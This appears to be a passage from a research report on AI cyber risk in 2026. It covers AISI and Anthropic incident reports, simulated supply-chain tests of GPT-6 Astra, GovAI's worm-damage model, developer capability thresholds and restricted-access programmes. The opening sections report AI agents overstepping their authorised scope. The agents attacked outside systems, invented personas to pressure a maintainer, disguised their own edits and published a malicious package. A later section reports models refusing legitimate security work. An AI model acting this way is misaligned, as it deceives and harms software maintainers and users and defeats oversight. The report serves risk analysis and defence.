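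AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an attempted supply-chain attack, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented the attempt from succeeding.

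The agents did all this to solve the exercise. AISI had neither told them to deceive anyone nor specifically forbidden it. OpenAI writes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond those networks. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents attacked outside targets even when they had everything they needed. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people or took them for part of the exercise.

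### A package that ran on 15 systems

Two days after AISI stopped its runs, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* calls the PyPI case the most serious incident and reports that a fourth incident came to light in August.

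The circumstances differed from those at AISI. Anthropic says it told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to noze, none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. A model relying on what it was told could have treated every system it found as part of the exercise.

The obstacles were different too. The agent in AISI's test needed a maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused. Publishing a new package on a registry normally requires no approval, so Mythos 5 had no maintainer to stop it. But a new package has few users, whereas code in an established project can reach everyone who installs the next version.

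After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as serious. Such behaviour was therefore very rare overall, but most of those transcripts presumably involved neither a difficult hacking task nor a working internet connection, so the search can't show how often models would behave this way when they have both.

### The simulated attacks of September 2026

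Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would behave the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this time other language models simulated the whole scenario, including the internet, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the stages of an attack. Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the exercise and proposed attacking a target outside it. It chose another developer's software, wrote malicious code and created false identities to submit it. It then sent harmless contributions to gain the reviewer's trust and posted supportive comments under other names. The reviewer approved the malicious code. A completed attack therefore seems to mean that the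 code was in the project, not just that Astra had proposed or tried to add it.

Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

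Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

These percentages combine how often a model tries an attack with how often it succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Astra and Sol each try in half of their runs, but Astra succeeds in 58% of its tries and Sol in 13%. Their completion rates would be 29% and 6.5%, close to the real ones, even though the two models are equally inclined to attack. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation. But the completion rates alone can't show how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from trying more often.

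The rates also depend on the simulated reviewer. If that reviewer was easier to fool than the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code, the same behaviour would succeed less often in reality. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack real software, especially with its classifiers on.

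### Misuse and unsanctioned action

OpenAI distinguishes between severe harm that malicious people could cause by using Astra and severe harm that Astra could cause by acting without authorisation. Both require a capable model, but only misuse requires a person who wants the attack to happen.

In Zero Energy, AISI told the models to break in, so their success is evidence of their capability but not of what they would do without being told. An attacker would also need access to such a model without its safeguards, a way into the target's network, and enough speed or stealth to deal with the network's defenders. Epoch AI reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that capability leads to damage immediately, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, because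 more people will probably be able to use such models without safeguards. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

The July incident and the September simulation are mainly evidence about how models behave, but they also show that models can attempt both the social and technical sides of a supply-chain attack. The agents were apparently trying to finish an exercise, which limits the comparison with NotPetya or the attack on Stryker, where people set out to destroy data. An agent trying to finish an exercise has no obvious reason to wipe a fleet, but it could still do serious damage if it saw a software supplier as a way to reach its goal.

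Developers can reduce misuse by refusing or banning dangerous users, but this would not have prevented the July incident, because the user was AISI. AISI has responded by restricting its ranges' internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

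## GovAI's estimate of the damage from AI-enabled worms

AISI's tests measure what a model can do inside a network, but not how much harm criminals would do with it. Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate this for one kind of attack, a worm that erases or encrypts data on a very large number of machines. They conclude that if AI enabled many more people to write elite exploits, such worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. The estimate is based on a simple formula and a small survey, which closed about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

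### Why elite exploits may be the bottleneck

An exploit counts as elite if it works against more than 10 million systems, needs no user action, and gives an outsider at least administrator's rights. Those rights let a worm destroy backups as well as files.

Halstead and Righetti start from a list of 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. Lone hackers probably wrote many of those released before 2005. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks of work, according to one study. Large worms by lone hackers disappeared from the list after Microsoft introduced regular patching and better email filters. The only worms on the list after 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both appeared within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers leak of NSA tools. Another worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive code and its developer soon shut it down.

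Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers who resell them to governments pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for each one. Halstead and Righetti argue that if ordinary professional hackers could write them, the extra supply would make prices collapse. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for a way to take over Android phones knowing only their phone numbers and email addresses, and received no viable entries. A preliminary analysis, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort Google's records of zero-days found in real attacks, identified about one elite exploit a year from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025. It traced none of them to a lone hacker of ordinary skill.

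By comparison, code that encrypts or wipes a machine sells for about $1,000. But the rest of a worm isn't necessarily easy to build. The leaked exploits were free to everyone in April 2017, yet only states used them to cause large-scale damage before most machines had the patch. Halstead and Righetti accept that this suggests less skilled attackers face a second obstacle. They estimate that WannaCry took between three person-months and two person-years to develop, not counting the exploit. An AI model good enough to write elite exploits would probably help with this work too, since both tasks depend on general programming ability.

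Halstead and Righetti are less sure that a very damaging worm needs an elite exploit. Expert reviewers suggested that a worm could combine many weaker exploits, infect the computers of people who visit a popular website, or change its own code to get past defences. Guan and colleagues' prototype used many different weaknesses and sometimes rewrote its code. Halstead and Righetti's estimate leaves out all these possibilities, so it doesn't cover the full risk from AI-enabled worms.

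### The formula and a worked example

The estimate compares a world without further progress in AI with one with "Elite Exploit Uplift". In the second world, a study finds that access to the leading AI models lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. These hackers are professionals who could spend several weeks and up to $10,000 on an attack. By default, the models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

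Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes. For each class *i*, they multiply two probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that a member of the class could create a data-destroying worm within a year, including the exploit. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it if able. The formula then combines the classes:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

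expected damage = chance of an attack × damage per attack

The extra risk from AI is the expected damage with the uplift minus the expected damage without it. The formula covers only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might inspire imitators or frighten organisations into improving their security.

The table uses the authors' own median estimates for the world without the uplift. The last column multiplies the other three.

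| Class of attacker | Willing | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4.2% chance of an attack in a year. If the attack cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be about $420 million a year, and if it cost $100 billion, $4.2 billion. Nearly all of the risk comes from states. Lone hackers are willing to launch such an attack but lack the ability, and the most capable states rarely have a reason to.

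If AI raises the lone professional's chance of writing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else, the chance of an attack by someone in that class becomes 0.85 × 0.25 × 0.08, or 1.7%, and the total chance of an attack rises to 5.8%. Expected damage increases by only about $160 million a year for a $10 billion worm and $1.6 billion a year for a $100 billion one.

If AI also raised the chance of building the rest of the worm from 8% to 50% (an invented figure), the total chance would be 14.4%. The extra damage would then be about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti report the same range from their full calculation, but they use different inputs, so the match is partly a coincidence. The example still shows that the damage estimate depends heavily on whether the model can help with the whole worm.

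The formula also fits large classes poorly, because it treats every member of a class as equally capable. A capability of 25% therefore means a one-in-four chance that all lone professionals can write the exploit, whereas the definition of the uplift implies that a quarter of them definitely can. Survey respondents put the number of lone professionals at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people.

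Suppose that ability varies from person to person and 8% of the people who can write the exploit can also build the rest. Then 2% of the class can do both. If there is an 85% chance that at least one person in the whole class would attack, and willingness is unrelated to ability, the chance that at least one of the capable 2% would attack is 1 − 0.15^0.02, or 3.7%. That is about twice the 1.7% from the simpler calculation. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate parameter.

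### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts responded.

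Both groups agreed with the authors that writing elite exploits is much harder than building the rest of a worm. Their agreement isn't fully independent evidence, because respondents had first read a 16-page version of the report, although that version left out the authors' probabilities.

They disagreed much more about who would attack. The last row of this table shows the result of applying the formula to each group's median estimates for all five classes. These results are approximate, since combining medians doesn't give the median of the group's combined answers.

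| | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experienced hackers willing | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 willing | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 willing | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of an attack in a year, without the uplift | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The rate since 2009 has been about 13% a year, so the authors' medians look low and the respondents' look high. The authors have reasons for their low figures. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn so much attention. A government that wants money also has little reason to release another worm, since WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, while North Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

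The first wave of the survey also asked directly about the risk in 2026, both with and without the uplift.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | about 12%, rising to 41% | about 5%, rising to 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | $15 billion, rising to $67 billion | $10 billion, rising to $33 billion |

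Halstead and Righetti use the baseline chances in the first row to calculate the expected yearly damage from a first major worm. They get $2.4 billion from the experts' figures (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million from the superforecasters' (90% interval: $110 million to $7.8 billion). If the damage per attack stays the same, the uplift would add about $6 billion a year on the experts' figures and $2 billion on the superforecasters'.

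The second row is harder to believe. Judging from history, data-destroying worms cost about $1 billion a year on average, and Halstead and Righetti consider baseline figures ten times as high implausible. Very unlikely disasters can inflate estimates of expected damage. For example, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself would add $1 billion to $10 billion. No one can check a probability that small against experience.

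The respondents agreed more closely on how much the uplift would multiply the risk, which was roughly three to five times by either measure. But very few experts took part, and the authors had chosen them partly because they were easy to reach. Some had also commented on drafts of the report.

The few experts also disagreed widely. Some thought that a state team of 100 had a 1–5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while others put the chance above 50%. The median of 27% may not describe what any of them believed.

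### A worst case of about $100 billion

To estimate how much damage a worm could do, Halstead and Righetti first imagine WannaCry without its kill switch, released before a patch existed. At its original speed, it would have reached 24 million machines after eight more hours and all 400 million vulnerable machines after about 13. They multiply these numbers by an estimated cost per machine to get damage of $210 billion in the first case and $3.9 trillion in the second.

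GovAI doesn't believe the higher figures. A worm slows down as it runs out of targets, and administrators would start disconnecting machines. The damage also wouldn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work.

Two other methods scale up Ukrainian officials' claims about NotPetya. If a worm cost the world 0.5% of its yearly output, as the finance minister claimed for Ukraine, the damage would be $408 billion. If it destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers and each cost $500 to replace, the hardware alone would cost $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion for this method, but that doesn't match the inputs they list. The difference hardly affects their conclusion, because they treat the figure as an underestimate.

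They give more weight to a 2019 study by the insurance market Lloyd's, which modelled ransomware that enters companies through deceptive emails and then spreads as a worm. In the mildest scenario, the worm encrypts about 30 million computers and costs $85 billion. In the most severe, it also deletes backups and costs $193 billion. Lloyd's assumed that the worm would infect only about 15% of the machines in a typical affected company, whereas NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank.

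Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. For a worm released today, they suggest a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. The low end, which is as costly as NotPetya, allows for newer versions of Windows being harder to attack and for modern security software that may notice when a machine starts scanning the network. When they put the survey answers into the formula, they use a lower minimum of $1 billion. At that minimum, a 4.2% chance of an attack would mean an expected loss of only $42 million a year.

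### Defenders have the same models

The formula assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, but software makers can use the same models to find flaws and write patches. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to benefit more at first, because AI does less to speed up installing patches. They think 90% of machines that run widely used software probably receive a patch within two weeks to three months, though recent data are poor. The risk would therefore rise for up to about three months after the release of a much more capable model.

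After that, the balance could shift toward defenders, because makers can remove flaws before they release a product. Halstead and Righetti think the benefits could begin after six to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. Much depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. As an invented example, suppose defenders fix 60% of the flaws in a program and attackers find ten. If the two searches are unrelated, the chance that defenders have fixed all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1%. If both sides use similar models and find the same flaws, the attackers may have nothing left to exploit.

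Survey respondents could account for defenders' use of AI when they estimated the risk directly. Several warned of a dangerous period just after new capabilities appear. Their estimates covered only 2026, so even if they were accurate, the risk could fall later as defenders catch up.

### Two policies that respondents rated

The survey's respondents also estimated how much two policies would reduce the risk, compared with releasing an open-weight model without safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would help, but individual answers varied widely.

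Under the first policy, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to stop users from getting around the refusals. Respondents expected this to work best against lone hackers. More capable attackers could get past the safeguards, and a developer would find it hard to tell an attacker from a security researcher. Many respondents also worried that a skilled group could steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. The policy assumes security that would stop only moderate theft attempts by individual hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants in its panels similarly worried that many kinds of attackers could adapt or weaponise a stolen model.

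The second policy gives selected defenders four months with an unrestricted model before the developer releases its weights publicly. Respondents often doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have a huge amount of software to check and may find more flaws than they can quickly fix. Some thought the later release would cancel most of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model indefinitely.

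The estimates of patching speed support the doubts about timing. If a patch takes three months to reach 90% of machines, the maker has only the first month to find the flaw and write the patch, compared with three and a half months if the patch takes two weeks to reach them.

The list of defenders is also short, consisting of Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations whose researchers look for flaws in return for rewards. Kaseya, SolarWinds and CrowdStrike would have no direct access, although attacks through the first two and a faulty update from CrowdStrike have already shown how many machines depend on each of them.

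### Forecasts that Mythos Preview overtook

According to the report's summary, the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative because models became much better at writing exploits in 2026. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would already meet the definition of Elite Exploit Uplift.

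No one has shown that it would. Demonstrating this would take a trial with moderately skilled hackers. Halstead and Righetti also found that no single exploit by Mythos Preview, not even its attack on FreeBSD, had every feature of an elite exploit.

The damage estimates are less outdated than the forecast dates, because respondents gave them on the assumption that the uplift had already happened. The expected timing of that uplift has changed. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap also applies to writing exploits, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview was due before the end of 2026.

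### Stolen authority instead of an elite exploit

Halstead and Righetti don't estimate the risk of an attack through a central deployment system. Such a system can give an attacker much of what an elite exploit provides, even on fully patched machines. The intruders at Stryker, for example, may never have used an exploit.

A lack of elite exploits is therefore not the main limit on attacks against a single organisation. But such attacks usually cause far less than $10 billion in damage. Stryker's shortfall in sales, for example, was about 3% of that amount.

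An attacker who wants to cause $10 billion in damage would probably need control of a supplier that many organisations share. The faulty CrowdStrike file reached 8.5 million machines. If a malicious update had erased those machines, and the damage per machine had been between $2,600 (from the Lloyd's study) and $17,000 (from NotPetya), the total would have been about $22 billion to $145 billion. This calculation is rough for the same reasons that Halstead and Righetti distrust their own extrapolations, but the range is similar to their estimate for a major worm. The attacker would not have needed an elite exploit to spread the damage.

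Getting control of such a supplier is the hard part, because few attackers have the patience and skill of the SolarWinds intruders, although the M.E.Doc attackers got far with stolen credentials. To estimate this risk with the formula, researchers would need to replace the chance of writing an elite exploit with the chance of taking over a major supplier. Neither the survey nor the history of worms provides that number. The estimates of willingness might still apply, since someone willing to release a destructive worm would probably also send a destructive update.

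An exploit doesn't have to be elite to help an attacker take over a supplier or a management server. The zero-days that REvil used against Kaseya's customers worked on a few thousand servers, not 10 million systems, but each server managed the computers of many businesses. Halstead and Righetti recommend that AI companies test whether their models can help people develop elite exploits. A model that can't do so could still be able to write the kind of exploit that REvil needed.

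## Restricting access to models that can write exploits

An AI company whose tests show that a model can write dangerous exploits has to decide who may use the model and for what. The largest developers have published policies that link safeguards to levels of ability. In 2026, two of them also limited a model's strongest hacking abilities to selected defenders, Anthropic with Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in September.

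### The levels that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems that society depends on and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if someone can give it only a general goal and it then plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

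Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

The policy aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, would not meet that definition, and the worst case Halstead and Righetti give for a worm, about $100 billion, would not quite meet it either. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but it could follow its definition and still accept some risk of another attack like NotPetya.

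The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the members' policies as of January 2026.

| Developer | What a model at the level can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example with new zero-day exploits, complex malware or large intrusions that are hard to detect |
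| Google DeepMind | give attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | break into a well-protected company network from start to finish, or exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft (Critical) | help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or help an expert carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

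The companies may have changed their wording since then. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. But it still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it classified Astra on 1 September.

None of these levels mentions worms, update channels or endpoint management systems, but their wording is broad enough to cover many attacks that involve them. Meta's level for company networks comes closest to what happened at Stryker. OpenAI also lists a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown as a research topic, but has no fixed level for it. That topic excludes self-copying that relies on hacking, so a worm like the Toronto prototype would presumably fall under cybersecurity.

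The Forum recommends that developers build threat scenarios by starting from the worst outcomes and studying past attacks, such as NotPetya and the Morris worm of 1988. It then advises them to describe the attacker, the flaws, each stage of the attack and the likely damage, and to look for the stages where a model's help would matter most.

A developer who did this for NotPetya would find that the attack took other abilities besides exploit writing, because the attackers also relied on stolen credentials. A test of exploit writing might miss every ability that mattered in the attack on Stryker, but a test of whole attacks, such as AISI's Zero Energy, would at least cover the search for an administrator's login.

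### From test results to a decision

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a single test can rarely show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, so developers should weigh several kinds of evidence together. Nobody has established which combination is enough. Many policies depend on terms such as "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, which have no agreed measure.

The policies also concentrate on unskilled attackers. The Forum acknowledges that they generally don't cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. That is a serious gap for attacks through central deployment systems, since governments attribute two such attacks, NotPetya and SolarWinds, to the Russian state.

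OpenAI had to use considerable judgement in classifying Astra. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that after a few days of tests and expert assessments it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed that level on 1 September, citing Astra's exploit tests and its attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen the stricter classification on incomplete evidence, as a cautious company should.

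OpenAI followed the rule about halting development less strictly. In July, agents running a cyber test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI says it had built sufficient safeguards by then. An internal group recommends whether safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

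The law requires some testing and reporting. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and to report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes large-scale cyberattacks among those risks. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks. Neither law sets a level of exploit-writing ability above which a company must withhold a model.

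### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that nobody trained the model specifically for it. Anthropic could not simply have left the ability out, so it restricted who could use the model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies whose software is critical and to open-source developers.

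Like Halstead and Righetti, Carlini and colleagues think attackers could benefit more from AI at first and defenders later. They compare AI with fuzzers, the kind of tool behind OSS-Fuzz. Fuzzers also worried people at first and are now a standard way to find flaws before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues intended Glasswing to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic also searched for flaws itself and reported them to the software's makers. Before sending the most serious reports, it had professional contractors check them so that makers would not receive thousands of doubtful ones. In 198 reports checked by hand, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. These checks make the reports more useful but take time.

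Anthropic and Google now have similar programmes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes Glasswing as a programme that gives vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google has started the Fairwind Program, which lets vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber restrictions.

### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI released Astra much more widely than Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, but let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work. It planned to extend this access to members of Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, which has had two tiers since August.

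| Access | Models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| General users | Astra with its full cyber safeguards | everything except dangerous cyber work |
| Daybreak Blue | general-purpose models with looser cyber safeguards | finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, handling incidents and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | models trained for security work | simulated attacks, exploit development and advanced research |

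Applicants may have to verify who they are, and OpenAI limits the work to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

The safeguards for general users have to stop them from using Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to attack such systems from start to finish. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to block dangerous requests, and it investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk.

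Automated monitors are another safeguard, meant to catch actions that no user asked for. They check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI says that monitoring can't replace training a model to behave well.

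The evidence on Astra's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Yet in AISI's September simulation, Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol. The models had different targets and much more room to act in AISI's test, so good results in OpenAI's test don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

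On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says is better than Astra at most cyber tasks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a few Daybreak Red customers received it first and that all approved Red customers would follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI also let more organisations and individual researchers join its early testing of Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue.

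The new model comes with monitoring, extra oversight of work on critical infrastructure, and a rule that limits high-risk tools to approved network addresses. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, it stayed within its permitted scope in 99.93% of runs of one test, compared with 94.49% for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber.

### Flaws found, fixed and patched

Firefox provides the clearest evidence that early access helps. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in its two-week search. Each fix removes a flaw that an attacker with a similar model might have found.

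But a discovery protects nobody until the software's maker writes a patch and users install it.

| Search | Flaws | Progress when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own search with Mythos Preview, April | thousands that it considered high or critical severity | makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of all potential flaws |
| Firefox, with GPT-6 Cyber, November | 81 of high severity | Mozilla had begun to release fixes |
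| Linux kernel, with GPT-6 Cyber, November | working exploits for 948, of which 588 were previously unknown | OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to maintainers with proposed patches |

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all of OpenAI's findings. But CNA describes fixes that were still pending, and a proposed patch is only a suggestion until a maintainer accepts it.

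The 271 fixes and the figures in the table don't show how many machines have the new versions. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users probably get a fix soon after Mozilla releases it. Linux servers often don't get a fix until an administrator installs the update and restarts them. In the meantime, attackers can use the patch to develop an exploit, so a large batch of fixes makes prompt installation more important.

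The 81 Firefox flaws found in November also suggest that one search with a strong model doesn't find all of a program's flaws. Some may have been in code that Mozilla added after Mythos Preview's search, and others may have needed a better model to find. Either way, the result supports the doubts of GovAI's survey respondents about whether four months of early access would be enough.

### Refused work and defenders who have to wait

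Security researchers also need to write exploits, for instance to check that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have found leading models often refuse their requests. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately wants and sometimes block work with no obvious connection to security.

Such errors are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 91.5% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 915 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 92% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A stricter filter would stop more attackers but would probably also block more legitimate work.

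Developers rely mainly on tiers such as Daybreak Blue and Red, because they can safely block less for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that manual vetting is hard to scale and that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements.

Those organisations may need help most. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), warned in testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that AI will particularly endanger small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may have ignored these operators until now because breaking in was not worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort.

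A small hospital may not need access to the model itself. If Microsoft uses the model to fix Windows, the hospital benefits when it installs the update. Such updates help less with weaknesses specific to one organisation, such as a default password or a badly configured server, which the Toronto worm exploited. They also don't stop an attacker from using an administrator's stolen password.

The reply also depends on the chosen group including the makers of all the important software, even smaller suppliers such as Kaseya. OpenAI has promised to use computing power to find and fix flaws in open-source software free of charge, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. This would help maintainers who have no access, but not the makers of closed-source management products.

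### How much time the restrictions buy

None of these restrictions applies to open-weight models. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models with the safeguards removed.

AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to later models, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. An equivalent of Astra would arrive between January and April 2027, which is compatible with Haigh's forecast. AISI's estimate is based on only two open-weight models, and the lag on its tasks may differ from the lag in writing difficult exploits.

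Meserole argues that distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers, makes the problem worse. It can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. CNA reports that OpenAI has seen more attempts to distill its models. Restricted access may lengthen the gap a little, because fewer people can collect answers to the most dangerous questions. Meserole represents companies that compete with the developers of distilled models, so those companies also have a commercial reason to oppose distillation.

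Whether four to seven months is enough depends largely on the software's makers. Anthropic gives them up to 90 days, with a possible 45-day extension, before it publishes details of a flaw. The table assumes that Anthropic reports a flaw on the first day of early access, and that 90% of machines then receive the patch within two weeks to three months, the range Halstead and Righetti give.

| Time the maker takes to release a patch | When 90% of machines have it |
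|---|---|
| 30 days | after about 1.5 to 4 months |
| 90 days | after about 3.5 to 6 months |
| 135 days | after about 5 to 7.5 months |

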